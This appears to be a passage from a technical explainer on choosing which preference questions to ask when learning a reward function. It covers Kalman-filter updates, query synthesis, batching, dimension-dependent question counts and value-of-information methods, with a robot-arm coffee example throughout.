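As an example, suppose a toy network has a single adjustable number z, and the reward gap equals z. The paper's settings are β = 7, a starting variance of 0.07 and V = 0.07. At z = 0 the prediction is 50%, so H = 1.75 and K = 0.43. If the person picks the first trajectory, one pass of the filter moves the estimate of z to 0.22 and cuts the variance to 0.017. Exact Bayesian updating would leave a variance of about 0.046, so the filter is overconfident, partly because it assumes a noise variance of 0.07 when a coin-toss answer has a variance of 0.25. The paper reports that performance is sensitive to the noise settings.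 Assuming too little noise leads to overfitting, and assuming too much leaves the model learning almost nothing.

After each update, the learner draws 100 values of z, turns each into a complete network and uses these networks to calculate information gain. It doesn't have to revisit old answers.

The main experiments used 12 tasks from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour that includes simulated running robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. In each run, a simulated person answered 60 questions drawn from a pool of 150,000 pairs and got roughly 5–15% of them wrong. Each model's score was the area under its learning curve, which measures how quickly it learned to predict held-out answers. PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than a five-network ensemble and 0.25 higher than dropout. Its lead over sampling only the network's last layer was 0.01, which could be chance (p = 0.064).

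Most of that advantage came from how PreferenceEKF updates the model, not from the questions it chose. Selecting questions by information gain raised its score by only 0.01 compared with random questions, which again could be chance (p = 0.077). Together, the differences imply that PreferenceEKF with random questions would still beat the ensemble with selected questions by about 0.04.

PreferenceEKF also did better in a separate test with five samples each, so using more samples doesn't explain the result either. It ended with a log-likelihood of −0.22 and the ensemble with −0.52, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 80% and 60% for the answer the person gave. With 100 networks, the ensemble reached 73%, close to PreferenceEKF's 77%, but the learner had to train all 100.

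PreferenceEKF is also much faster. With active selection, a run took about 12 minutes, compared with 13 hours for last-layer sampling and nearly six hours for a Laplace approximation of the whole network. It was roughly five times as fast as the ensemble. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favours PreferenceEKF, because the other methods retrain on every answer so far. But when they limited all the methods to the same amount of computation, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods failed to learn.

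A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. On a simulated walking task, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods. It came second to the ensemble on the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. That test used one task and three random seeds.

V-D4RL replaces the robot's joint positions with camera images. A ten-frame clip contains 211,680 numbers, too many for the filter, so a pretrained image network first compresses it to 512. The learner also started with 150 answered questions instead of eight. On three tasks, PreferenceEKF performed about as well as the ensemble, and dropout did worse. Active selection helped on average, though not consistently.

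Although some methods predicted preferences better than others, controllers trained on each method's learned rewards performed about equally well. With labels from a crowd of real people, no method predicted the answers well or benefited from active selection, probably because the people disagreed with each other. A Gaussian has only one peak, so it can't represent several incompatible sets of preferences.

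### Where the pairs come from

N trajectories form N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the number of trajectories roughly quadruples the number of pairs. With 1,000 trajectories there are 499,500 pairs, and scoring them all against 1,000 weight vectors requires computing about 500 million answer probabilities per question.

The trajectories don't have to be good. Biyik and colleagues generate their pools from random actions and point out that comparisons between bad trajectories can still reveal the right reward if they cover the features well.

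If the candidate pairs don't vary two features separately, no method of scoring the pairs can recover the two weights. Suppose the coffee arm's pool contains only movements in which getting farther from the laptop also tilts the cup by the same amount on the feature scale. Every pair then has equal differences in laptop distance and tilt, so the answers depend only on the sum of those two weights. Weights of 0.4 and −0.6 would fit exactly as well as 0.1 and −0.3, since both sum to −0.2, no matter how many questions the human answered.

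Synthesis can look for the missing pair, but the search is hard. For the coffee arm, it would have to choose 294 numbers (seven joint angles at 21 waypoints for each of two trajectories), and it may get stuck on a mediocre local peak. Katz and colleagues run each search from ten random starting points and keep the best result. Synthesising questions one at a time led to poor learning on a simulated lunar lander and a ball-tossing robot. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) suspect that local peaks were the cause. In the 2024 study, synthesis couldn't produce questions for a mobile robot with an arm in a reasonable time.

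Even a successful search can produce absurd motion, like the crashing and reversing cars in the previous section. Katz and colleagues prefer to choose questions by the disagreement score, which gives more realistic motion. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions chosen this way, and adding a learned feature improved predictions of their preferences for 14 of them. The study didn't compare the realistic questions with the strange ones, so we don't know how much information is lost by choosing realistic ones.

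Synthesis also requires predicting what a sequence of actions will do. Without a simulator, the learner can train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and apply it repeatedly to produce an imagined trajectory called a rollout. This lets a person judge a movement that pours coffee over the laptop without the robot performing it. But the model's errors accumulate. If each step made the existing error 10% larger, it would be almost seven times as large after 20 steps. A search for high-scoring pairs may also favour trajectories on which the model is wrong, and the person would then be comparing movements the robot can't make.

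### Constructing the pair directly

Info-Synth, the method in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, replaces most of the search with a formula. It assumes that the person has an ideal point in some space of options and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The answer model makes people unreliable when two options are nearly identical and also when they are very far apart. The learner's posterior over the ideal point is roughly Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the two options are

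μ + r v₁ and μ − r v₁

Centring the pair on μ makes both answers equally likely. The vector v₁ is the direction in which the learner is most uncertain, so the answer should be informative. Only the distance r needs a numerical search, which starts from the square root of the total variance.

Suppose the learner is estimating the ideal path for the coffee cup. Its best guess is 30 cm from the laptop and 20 cm above the table, with standard deviations of 8 cm and 6 cm. The total variance is 8² + 6² = 100, so r starts at 10 cm. The question compares a path 20 cm from the laptop with one 40 cm away, both 20 cm above the table. As the learner's uncertainty falls, the two options move closer together.

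The formula works only if the system can produce any point in the space. With a fixed set of options, the learner must find an available pair close to the ideal one. Choosing the nearest option to each ideal point separately can change the pair's direction or centre. Info-Synth instead filters whole pairs, either by estimating how much information each would lose by deviating from the ideal pair or, in high-dimensional spaces, by using a measure that takes less computation: how far the pair's centre and direction are from ideal. It then computes the exact information gain for the remaining pairs.

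In simulations with ten dimensions and 100 options, learning was as good with the first filter as with scoring every pair, and it took less time. The filter that needs less computation did about as well as full scoring on text summaries with 128 dimensions, using recorded preferences from three people. Info-Synth also had the lowest tracking error when a simulated judge's answers were used to tune three settings of a simulated wheeled robot, although choosing from a pool sometimes came close. The evidence so far therefore comes from spaces where points are easy to turn into options, which is much harder to do for a seven-jointed arm avoiding a laptop.

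### Pool against synthesis for a predictive controller

El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, tried both sources of pairs on model predictive control, where a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The learner had to find the objective that the plans should optimise. The test system was three masses connected by springs. A simulated judge preferred the trajectory that settled sooner and broke ties in favour of the one that used less force.

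The pool method multiplied the uncertainty of the predicted answer by a measure of diversity. This measure was the distance from the new pair to the nearest pair already asked about, plus the distance between the two trajectories in the new pair. The second distance kept the learner from pairing nearly identical trajectories.

The synthesis method chose a starting state far from earlier ones, then paired a trajectory from the current learned controller with one from a randomly chosen earlier controller. It therefore produced only movements that some controller would actually make. Both methods started with 20 answered pairs and made 20 more queries.

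| Source of pairs | Answered pairs | Average settling time (steps) | Longest settling time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the pool | 40 | 8.48 | 13 |
| Synthesis | 40 | 9.55 | 19 |
| Whole pool | 300 | 8.86 | 17 |

Both methods beat random selection. In comparisons with a controller trained on all 300 pairs, across 200 starting states, the judge preferred the pool-trained controller 101 times and the synthesis-trained controller 98 times. The pool-trained controller had better settling times, while the synthesis-trained one tended to use less force in ties. El Hasnaouy and colleagues warn that their synthesis method doesn't explore and can get stuck, because one trajectory always comes from the current controller.

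The count of 40 understates the number of questions needed in practice. After each question, the researchers trained two versions of the controller and kept the one with the better worst-case settling time. A real user would have had to compare the two, adding at least one question per round.

### Asking several questions at once

Resampling the posterior and searching for a new pair after every answer can leave the person waiting. In the 2018 study, synthesising each question took between 79 and 189 seconds. Choosing ten questions at a time from a pool reduced this to about 4–6 seconds per question. The 2024 study reports 36–146 seconds per question for synthesis and about 3 seconds for batches. At 146 seconds each, 50 questions would mean two hours of waiting, compared with under three minutes at 3 seconds each.

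Taking the ten highest-scoring pairs makes a poor batch. Scores change gradually with the features, so the closest neighbours of the best pair usually score almost as well, and the top ten can be ten versions of the same question. As with pair B earlier, repeating a question adds little, and the learner can't adjust for the repetition because it chooses all ten pairs before seeing any answers.

Scoring whole batches would solve this, but there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from 200. Bıyık and Sadigh use cheaper methods. They first keep the 200 highest-scoring pairs from a pool of 500,000, then apply one of three rules to their feature differences:

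- **Medoids** groups the pairs into ten clusters and asks about the most central pair in each.
- **Boundary medoids** does the same using only pairs on the outer edge of the set, which are farther apart.
- **Successive elimination** finds the two most similar pairs, discards the one with the lower score and repeats until ten remain.

The 2024 study adds a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. In a simple version, the probability of a two-question batch is proportional to

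q₁² q₂² (1 − s²)

where q₁ and q₂ are the questions' information gains and s is their similarity, from 0 to 1. Two near-duplicates worth 0.7 bits each, with a similarity of 0.95, get a value of 0.023. Replacing one with a 0.5-bit question whose similarity to the other is only 0.2 raises this to 0.118. The learner builds the batch by repeatedly adding the question that increases the value most.

With 100 simulated reward functions per task, this method learned fastest of the batch methods on four of five tasks, and successive elimination learned fastest on the fifth, the lunar lander. Taking the top ten was worst or tied for worst on every task.

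Batches save time but require more questions, since nine of the questions in a batch of ten are chosen without the latest answer. On a simple linear system in the 2018 study, choosing one question at a time took the fewest questions to reach a given accuracy. The theoretical guarantee is also ten times weaker for batches of ten, so removing 90% as much volume as the best adaptive strategy can take 23 times as many questions. That bound is pessimistic because it assumes nine of the ten questions in each batch are useless.

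The reported time savings reflect two changes, batching and choosing pairs from a pool, because the one-at-a-time method synthesises its pairs. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that one-at-a-time selection from a pool would still be slow because of the repeated sampling and scoring. Ten people tried successive elimination, each answering 150 questions for driving and 150 for tossing. The researchers judged by eye that about 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and 100 for tossing.

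Several people can answer a batch at the same time if their preferences are similar. For a single user, both studies suggest using small batches at first, when each answer changes the posterior most, and larger ones later.

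## Why the number of questions grows with dimension

The coffee arm has only three reward weights. A household robot might need eight or more, for features such as speed, noise and distance to the person's face, and a neural reward model can have thousands. Every extra weight adds another value to estimate and makes a randomly chosen question less likely to help.

### Counting the answers

Suppose the learner wants to get within a distance ε of the person's true weights. If w has length at most one, it lies somewhere in a d-dimensional unit ball, where d is the number of weights. A ball of radius ε has only εᵈ times the volume, so covering every possible w takes at least (1/ε)ᵈ of these small balls. Meanwhile, k yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 2ᵏ ways, and each way leads to one final estimate. The learner therefore needs

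2ᵏ ≥ (1/ε)ᵈ, which means k ≥ d log₂(1/ε)

For ε = 0.1, this gives the third column below. The last two columns are rough estimates for people who make mistakes.

| Weights (d) | Regions to tell apart | Perfect answers | Answers with 10% errors | Bradley-Terry answers, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10³ | 10 | 19 | 144 |
| 4 | 10⁴ | 14 | 25 | 256 |
| 8 | 10⁸ | 27 | 50 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 333 | 626 | 160,000 |

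No method of choosing questions can guarantee this accuracy with fewer questions than the third column lists, and a learner that stops early may have little chance of reaching it. With eight weights, 20 perfect answers would bring the learner within 0.1 of the true weights at most about 1% of the time (2²⁰/10⁸), assuming that all weight vectors in the ball were equally likely beforehand.

If the person presses the wrong button 10% of the time whatever the question, each answer provides at most 0.53 bits, and the totals nearly double. Bradley-Terry answers are harder still to learn from, because weight vectors that lie close together predict almost the same answer probabilities. The Fisher information gives an idea of how many answers are needed. With β = 5 and feature differences no longer than one, each answer adds at most β²/4 = 6.25 to the total information, which has to be spread over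 d directions. After n answers, the variance in each direction is about d/(6.25n) at best, and the sum over all d directions is d²/(6.25n). Getting this sum down to 0.1² takes 16d² answers. For the coffee arm that's 144, more than most people would put up with.

*Beyond Labels* (2026) studies questions in which people rank several options or select one. It derives lower and upper bounds on the expected number of questions, and both rise with dimension. Uncertainty still shrinks exponentially with the number of questions, as it does with perfect answers, but the upper bound relies on each question providing some minimum amount of information. As the candidates being compared get closer together, the information from a Bradley-Terry answer eventually falls below any such minimum. Rankings help because they have more possible outcomes. Four movements can be ranked in 24 ways, so one ranking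 can provide up to 4.6 bits, though it presumably takes the person longer.

The relevant dimension is the number of unknown weights, which depends on how the designer describes the behaviour. A coffee-arm trajectory consists of 147 joint angles, and learning a reward with a separate weight for each would take at least 489 perfect answers instead of ten. Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the small version of GPT-2, an early language model, and learning a weight for each of those would take at least 2,552.

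Even these figures depend on the reward being a weighted sum. When the person prefers a path farther from the laptop, the answer gives information about the laptop weight, which applies everywhere in the behaviour space. Without that structure, the learner has to learn about each region separately. Dividing every feature into ten bands gives 1,000 cells for three features and 100 million for eight. With eight features, if the rewards in different cells are unrelated, a learner that compares two cells at a time needs at least 50 million questions to include every cell once. In general the number of cells is (1/ε)ᵈ. The linear case had the same number of regions, but each answer could rule out half of those remaining.

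Practical methods for learning a reward assume that similar trajectories have similar rewards, explicitly in Gaussian processes and less explicitly in neural networks. How much this assumption reduces the number of questions depends on how smooth people's preferences are. A preference such as "never over the laptop" isn't smooth, because the reward drops abruptly when a trajectory crosses the laptop's edge.

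### What a random pair reveals

An answer provides information only along the direction of x, the difference between the two trajectories' features. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given direction the learner needs information about.

In the simplest case, the learner has narrowed the weights down to two candidates, w and its exact opposite −w, each of length one. The person's answer depends on w · x, which for an x of length one is the cosine of the angle between w and x. For a random x in d dimensions, the size of this cosine is typically about 1/√d, or 0.1 when d = 100. With β = 5, the person then picks the first trajectory 62% of the time if their weights are w and 38% of the time if they are −w. The answer provides 1 − h(0.62), or about 0.04 bits. If x points exactly along w, the probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7%, and the answer provides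 0.94 bits. The learner would need more than 20 typical random questions to get as much information as from one aligned question.

| Dimensions | Typical cosine | Bits from a typical random pair | Random pairs with a cosine above 0.5 in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1 in 2 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1 in 6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1 in 10 million |

Random questions are fine with three features, but with 100 they mostly waste the person's time, which is the basic argument for active selection. The same geometry applies to any two candidates w₁ and w₂, since only the part of x along w₁ − w₂ can distinguish them.

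But the last column is a problem for the active learner too, because it has to find the useful pair. In 100 dimensions, the best of 500,000 random pairs would typically have a cosine of about 0.45 and provide 0.55 bits. That is much better than 0.04, but the learner has to score half a million pairs to find it, and a pool of a few thousand would do worse. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* optimises the pair directly to avoid this computation. Synthesis can aim for a cosine of 1, provided the robot can make two movements that differ in that way and no other.

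The example also favours active selection, because it assumes the learner has already narrowed the answer to w or −w. At the start, every direction is equally uncertain, so all feature differences of the same length are equally informative and choosing among them gains nothing. Active selection helps later, once the remaining uncertainty lies mostly in a few directions that random pairs rarely line up with.

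*Improving through Interaction* derives which pairs of trajectories have the highest information gain once the learner has an estimate of the weights. When the reward is linear and the features lie in a unit ball, the learner is most uncertain about the answer if x, the difference between the two trajectories' features, is at right angles to the estimate, because both trajectories then have the same estimated reward. The person's own uncertainty is smallest when the trajectories are as far apart as possible. In 100 dimensions, a random x is almost at right angles to the estimate. Random querying therefore nearly meets the first condition without selecting for it, which may be one reason the advantage of information gain can shrink as dimensions are added.

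### Ranking with few comparisons

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) makes the best-known theoretical case for choosing comparisons actively. In its setup, each of n objects is at a known point in a d-dimensional space. The person has an ideal point in the same space and prefers whichever object is closer to it. The learner must rank all n objects. The setup also covers weighted-sum rewards, since they rank objects as an extremely distant ideal point would.

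The geometry rules out almost all rankings. The answer to a comparison between two trajectories shows which side of a dividing plane the ideal point is on. Together, these planes cut the space into cells, one for each possible ranking. For n trajectories described by d features, the number of cells grows roughly as n²ᵈ. With 100 trajectories and three features, about 19 billion rankings are possible, compared with about 10¹⁵⁸ if any order were allowed. Finding the right ranking therefore takes at least 35 error-free answers, compared with at least 525 if any order were allowed.

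Their algorithm takes the objects in random order and compares each new one with those it has ranked. It asks the person only if the earlier answers leave the result open. Once k objects are ranked, each comparison with the next object has a probability of roughly d/k² of being open, up to a constant. There are k such comparisons, so the new object requires about d/k questions. Summed over all n objects, the total is proportional to d log n. In simulations with 100 objects and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions.

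Asking random questions is very inefficient for this task. Each cell is bounded by at least d planes, and the ranking isn't certain until the questions have covered all of them. For the 100 trajectories with three features, it takes about 3,900 of the 4,950 possible comparisons to have even a 50% chance of including the right ones.

The gap is so large partly because the learner must get the entire ranking right, including the order of trajectories that are nearly tied. Someone setting up a coffee robot doesn't care which of two terrible paths is worse. Jamieson and Nowak also show that if the learner correctly ranks m randomly chosen objects, any ranking that fits them gets only a fraction on the order of d/m² of all pairs wrong. A roughly correct ranking therefore takes far fewer questions, and asking random questions is less impractical when that is enough.

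The d log n result rests on these assumptions:

- The learner knows where every object lies in the space.
- The person never gives an answer that contradicts the true ranking.
- The count is an average over equally likely rankings. Some arrangements of objects require at least n − 1 questions in the worst case, even in two dimensions.

Relaxing the second assumption means asking many more questions. If mistakes are independent, the learner can repeat each question and take a majority vote. But a person who misjudges a comparison once will often misjudge it again, so a second version of the algorithm takes the vote over related comparisons instead. Jamieson and Nowak tested it on human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were, with the signals represented in two or three dimensions. It asked for 14.5% of all comparisons in two dimensions and 18.5% in three, or roughly 720 and 920 questions.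 The resulting rankings disagreed with the human judgements on 31% and 29% of pairs, compared with 23% and 21% for the best fit based on the signals' positions. The algorithm asked far fewer questions than there were comparisons, but far more than the 35 that would be enough if every answer were correct.

### When choosing questions saves almost nothing

Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, studies the closely related problem of learning to sort points into two classes by asking for labels. A preference query also asks for one of two labels. If the reward is linear and the human makes no mistakes, the answer depends only on whether w · x is positive, so the learner is looking for a dividing plane through the origin.

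Active learning does well when the feature differences are spread evenly over all directions. An active learner then needs on the order of d log(d/ε) answers, where ε is now the fraction of future answers it predicts wrongly, while a learner that asks random questions needs on the order of d/ε. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% multiplies the random learner's count by ten, but with eight weights it raises the active learner's count by only about half. Both counts grow with dimension, so an active learner still needs more answers when features are added, but it needs far fewer additional answers to reduce its error.

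If the plane doesn't have to pass through the origin, the saving can disappear, even in two dimensions. Dasgupta places the points on a circle and considers rules that label everything positive except one small slice containing a fraction ε of the points. About 1/ε of these slices fit on the circle without overlapping. Asking about a point in one slice only slightly changes how likely each of the others is to be the exception, so any active learner needs about 1/ε questions.

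Suppose the person using the coffee arm doesn't mind where the cup goes as long as it avoids a pile of handwritten notes, which could be in any of 100 places. If each path crosses only one of these places, comparing it with a path known to be harmless tests only that place, so it takes about 50 questions to have an even chance of finding the notes. If each path could cross half of the remaining places, a binary search would find the notes in at most seven questions.

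Such useful questions may exist but be very rare. In another of Dasgupta's examples, a small fraction τ of the points divides the remaining candidates evenly. The learner can find the rule quickly if its pool contains one of these points, which requires a pool of about 1/τ points. If only one path in a million crosses enough places to be useful, a pool of 10,000 will probably contain none, and the learner has to check the places one by one. Synthesis can help here because it can construct a rare path directly instead of relying on chance to produce one.

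The difficulty also depends on the person's rule. If the rule splits the circle into two large parts, a few random questions will find a point on each side, and binary search can then locate the boundaries. Someone who objects to 30% of the paths is therefore much easier to learn from than someone who objects to 1%, even though the learner starts with the same set of possible rules.

Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman argue in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* that people have read too much into results like these. The 1/ε figure is the number of questions needed both to find a good rule and to prove that it is good. If there are no notes on the table, a learner that assumes so is right from the start, although it would have to check nearly everywhere to be sure. If there is an exception covering a fraction v of the cases, random questions find it after about 1/v attempts, and binary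 search then locates its boundaries. Balcan and colleagues prove that, for a very broad range of problems without labelling errors, given any passive learner, some active learner eventually needs far fewer questions.

They are right about the theory, but "eventually" may be too late for someone limited to a few dozen questions. On either account, it takes about 100 attempts to discover an objection that applies to 1% of paths. With hot coffee near a laptop, it also matters whether the robot has good evidence that its behaviour is acceptable. Without that evidence, the learner has no basis for deciding when to stop asking, even if its estimate happens to be right.

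### Information gain falls behind random questions

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) tested how dimension affects active selection for assistive robots such as exoskeletons, which people wear to help them walk. The robot's settings affect outcomes such as the user's energy use, and the user's reward depends on those outcomes. The learner knows neither relationship at first, so it trains a forward model to predict outcomes from settings and a Gaussian process to estimate the reward from outcomes. In each round the user tries one new setting and compares it with the previous one.

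Park and Collins simulated all 30 users, giving each one a random smooth function from settings to outcomes and another from outcomes to reward. They added noise to the robot's movements, the measurements and the user's judgements. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the user reversed 24% of comparisons when the rewards differed by 0.02, but only 0.2% when they differed by 0.08. The learner could ask up to 1,000 questions, and the target was to predict preferences with 10% error on a test set that mixed easy and hard comparisons.

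With eight outcomes and eight settings, the three ways of choosing questions compared as follows. The times assume two minutes per question.

| Method | Questions to reach 10% error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Random querying | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| Information gain | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

Information gain reduced the number of questions by 41% at this size. It also did well with fewer dimensions, but its advantage shrank as Park and Collins added dimensions, and it needed more questions than random querying at the highest dimension they tested. Their own method, boundary lookahead, kept its advantage throughout.

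They attribute this to information gain favouring questions about parts of the space where the reward model has hardly any data. The model's samples extrapolate into these regions differently, so they predict different answers, which makes the questions appear informative. But the answers often reveal only the user's preferences within those regions.

In the Gaussian process that Park and Collins used, two points separated by the typical distance between random points in a unit cube have a reward correlation of about 0.67 in two dimensions, 0.21 in eight and 0.02 in 20. An answer about one outcome is therefore informative about most of the others in two dimensions, but about almost none of them in 20. As a result, the learner in 20 dimensions can keep finding new places where its reward samples differ.

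Boundary lookahead scores a question by how much it would help with other questions:

1. Sample at least 4,000 possible settings and predict the outcome of each.
2. Keep the 32 settings that combine high information gain with a forward prediction that more data could improve. These are the target set. They lie roughly along the boundary where the learner can't tell whether the user would prefer the new setting to the previous one.
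3. Make a shortlist of up to 24 settings to try next: 16 with the highest scores from step 2, four whose outcomes are especially uncertain, and four at random.
4. For each setting on the shortlist, work out how both models would change after either answer.
5. Choose the setting that is expected to leave the least uncertainty about the target set.

If U is the average information gain still available from comparisons in the target set, the score is

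score = U(now) − E[U(after the answer)]

A question about an isolated corner gets a low score because its answer would hardly change the learner's predictions about the target set. The extra computation is small, since choosing a question took 1.15 seconds instead of 0.78.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Boundary lookahead also rewards questions that improve the forward model, while the information-gain method assumed the predicted outcome was correct. When the prediction was wrong, the user compared a different pair from the one the learner had scored. Information gain also produced less accurate forward models than random querying, whereas lookahead matched random querying. The number of settings rose with the number of outcomes, so predicting the outcomes also became harder. A robot arm that can calculate its distance from the laptop in advance wouldn't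 have this prediction problem, so information gain might work better there.

Park and Collins also sorted the test comparisons by difficulty. Lookahead helped most when the two rewards were close. Information gain did worse than random querying on the easiest comparisons, where the rewards differed by at least 0.16. This is worrying because mistaking a much worse outcome for a better one is likely to matter more than misjudging a near-tie.

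Noise increased the number of questions every method needed, but it also increased the relative advantage of active selection. When lookahead was used to choose the questions, the error of a linear reward model levelled off above 10% because the model couldn't represent the users' curved preferences. The error rose sharply when the model left out an outcome that the user cared about, while including irrelevant outcomes did modest harm. Dropping features to reduce the dimension is therefore risky unless the designer is fairly sure that the person doesn't care about them.

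Better predictions of the user's preferences don't necessarily make a better robot, though. An error matters only if it makes the learner choose worse settings, and many errors may be about outcomes it would never choose. Park and Collins haven't yet tested the method on people, so we don't yet know whether the settings it picks would make an exoskeleton better to wear.

### Unnecessary queries

If the robot needs all eight weights to within 0.1, no method can learn them from fewer than 27 answers, and human error raises that minimum. Any questions beyond the minimum are avoidable in principle. In the Park and Collins simulation, at least 545 of the 958 random questions were avoidable, because lookahead reached the same accuracy with 413. Nobody has calculated the minimum for that problem, so it is unknown how many of those 413 were also avoidable.

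An unnecessary query is one that the learner could have skipped with little or no loss, judging by what it knew when it asked. There are four reasons why a query may be unnecessary:

- **The answer is predictable.** Every plausible w gives nearly the same confident answer. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm skips the questions whose answers follow logically from earlier ones.
- **The person can't answer it.** The choice is close to a coin toss under every plausible w, usually because the two options are nearly identical.
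- **It is redundant.** Other questions, either already answered or in the same batch, provide most of the same information.
- **It is irrelevant to behaviour.** The answer would change the estimated weights but not what the robot does.

A question may be worth asking even if the learner is 90% sure of the answer, because a wrong guess could have serious consequences. Repeating a question can also help if the person sometimes answers incorrectly.

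Information gain gives low scores to predictable and unanswerable questions, and to repeated ones if the learner updates its beliefs after every answer. But it treats all uncertainty about the reward as equally worth removing. Suppose the coffee arm can make only two movements, trajectories A and B from the first section, and the learner is unsure whether the person's weights are (0.4, 0.6, −0.6) or (0.5, 0.5, −0.6). A's reward is 0.44 under the first set and 0.49 under the second, while B's is 0.24 and 0.19. The robot should choose A in either case, so a question that separated the two sets of weights would have positive information gain even though the answer would not change the robot's choice.

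## Asking only what would change the behaviour

Suppose two people use the coffee robot. One thinks tipping the cup by 90 degrees is far worse than tipping it by 60. The other thinks both are equally bad, because the coffee ends up on the table either way. A learner could tell them apart by having them compare a 60-degree tilt close to the laptop with a 90-degree tilt farther away. The answer might provide nearly a full bit of information about the reward, but the robot would carry the cup upright for either person.

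Two reward functions are behaviour-equivalent if they lead the system to do the same thing. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) argues that good decisions don't require complete knowledge of someone's preferences. High-dimensional rewards presumably lead to more questions that only distinguish behaviour-equivalent rewards, because each extra feature adds uncertainty whether or not it affects the choice of movement.

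### Expected value of information

The most direct remedy is to score a question by how much better the next decision should be once the learner has the answer. This is the expected value of information:

EVOI(query) = Σ_answers P(answer) × max E[R(trajectory) | answer] − max E[R(trajectory)]

Each maximum is over the trajectories the robot could choose. The first term is the expected reward of the best choice after hearing the answer, and the second is the expected reward of the best choice now.

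The two candidate sets of weights from the first section, (0.4, 0.6, −0.6) and (0.2, 0.9, −0.2), each have a probability of 50%. Trajectory A has a reward of 0.44 under the first set and 0.41 under the second, while B has 0.24 and 0.66. Without asking, the robot should choose B, which has an expected reward of 0.45. If it asks the person to compare A and B, there is a 48% chance that they pick A, in which case the robot should switch to A, with an expected reward of 0.433. If they pick B, the robot keeps B, and its expected reward rises to 0.552. Weighted by the probability of each answer, the average is 0.495, so asking raises the expected reward by about 0.045.

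In the example that ended the previous section, A was better under both sets of weights, so every question is worth exactly zero.

Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) use this score for recommender systems in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*. They argue that information gain is easier to compute but often selects questions about things that don't affect the recommendation. Computing the value of a single question means finding the best option after each possible answer. With 30,000 trajectories and 1,000 sampled weight vectors, that takes on the order of 100 million operations per pair.

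One shortcut is to start with any pair, find the trajectory that would be best after each possible answer, and use those two trajectories as the new pair. If the person makes no mistakes, the new pair is at least as useful to ask about as the old one, and the learner can repeat the step until the pair stops changing. Vendrov and colleagues also use gradients to search for pairs, letting the options' attributes vary freely and then replacing each invented option with the nearest real one.

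Unlike information gain, the score can be zero for questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the robot would give up trajectory B only after two answers in favour of A. Neither question changes the decision by itself, so both score zero, and a learner that looks one question ahead would never ask the first.

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) uses the expected value of information to decide when a robot should interrupt someone. While working, the robot asks the person to compare two actions only if the best question's value exceeds a threshold. Implementations should use the formula above, because the version printed in the paper takes the maximum separately for each possible reward before averaging, which makes every question worth zero.

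The method was tested with 22 people in a driving simulation, where the car could change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. One comparison method queried the person when the value of its best action was uncertain, and another did so at random times.

| | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Immediate repeats of a question | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
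| Average deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The method made almost as many queries as the random baseline, so the benefit came mostly from making better queries at better times. In simulated block pushing, it made significantly fewer queries than both baselines and scored higher. In a gridworld, a simple test environment of squares, the uncertainty baseline did worse than random. Its queries often had little to do with the decisions that mattered, and it could reach places where it needed to make a query but never did.

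### Distinguishing the plausible best policies

The expected value of information works well when the robot has a short list of options. In reinforcement learning, the options are policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state, and there are far too many to list. Information-directed reward learning narrows them down to a few that might be best. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

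1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and find a good policy for each.
2. Choose the two policies, π₁ and π₂, for which the learner is least sure of the difference in return, G(π₁) − G(π₂). The return G is the total reward a policy is expected to collect.
3. Ask the question that has the highest information gain about that difference:

query = argmax I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer)

In the coffee task, the difference in return is w · d, where d is the difference between the two policies' average features. If both policies keep the cup level, the tilt entry of d is zero. If the learner's beliefs about the three weights are also independent, a question only about tilt scores zero.

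Lindner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that can take four steps to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Both plausible routes pick up a cherry and neither reaches a pear, so the robot needs only two questions instead of four, one about the apple and one about the corn.

Choosing questions to learn about the difference in return between policies avoids two problems with maximising information about which policy is best. That approach would require a distribution over all policies, and it would use questions to decide between policies that are almost equally good.

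The largest gains came from a test in which a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The simulated expert rated short clips instead of comparing them. After 20 ratings, a swimming robot's regret (how far its return fell short of the best policy's) was 2.4 with this method, 11.8 with random questions and 13.3 with information gain about the whole reward. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. The learned reward wasn't necessarily more accurate overall. The method asked about clips near the start first and about later parts of the corridor as the robot advanced, while the others asked about the entire corridor.

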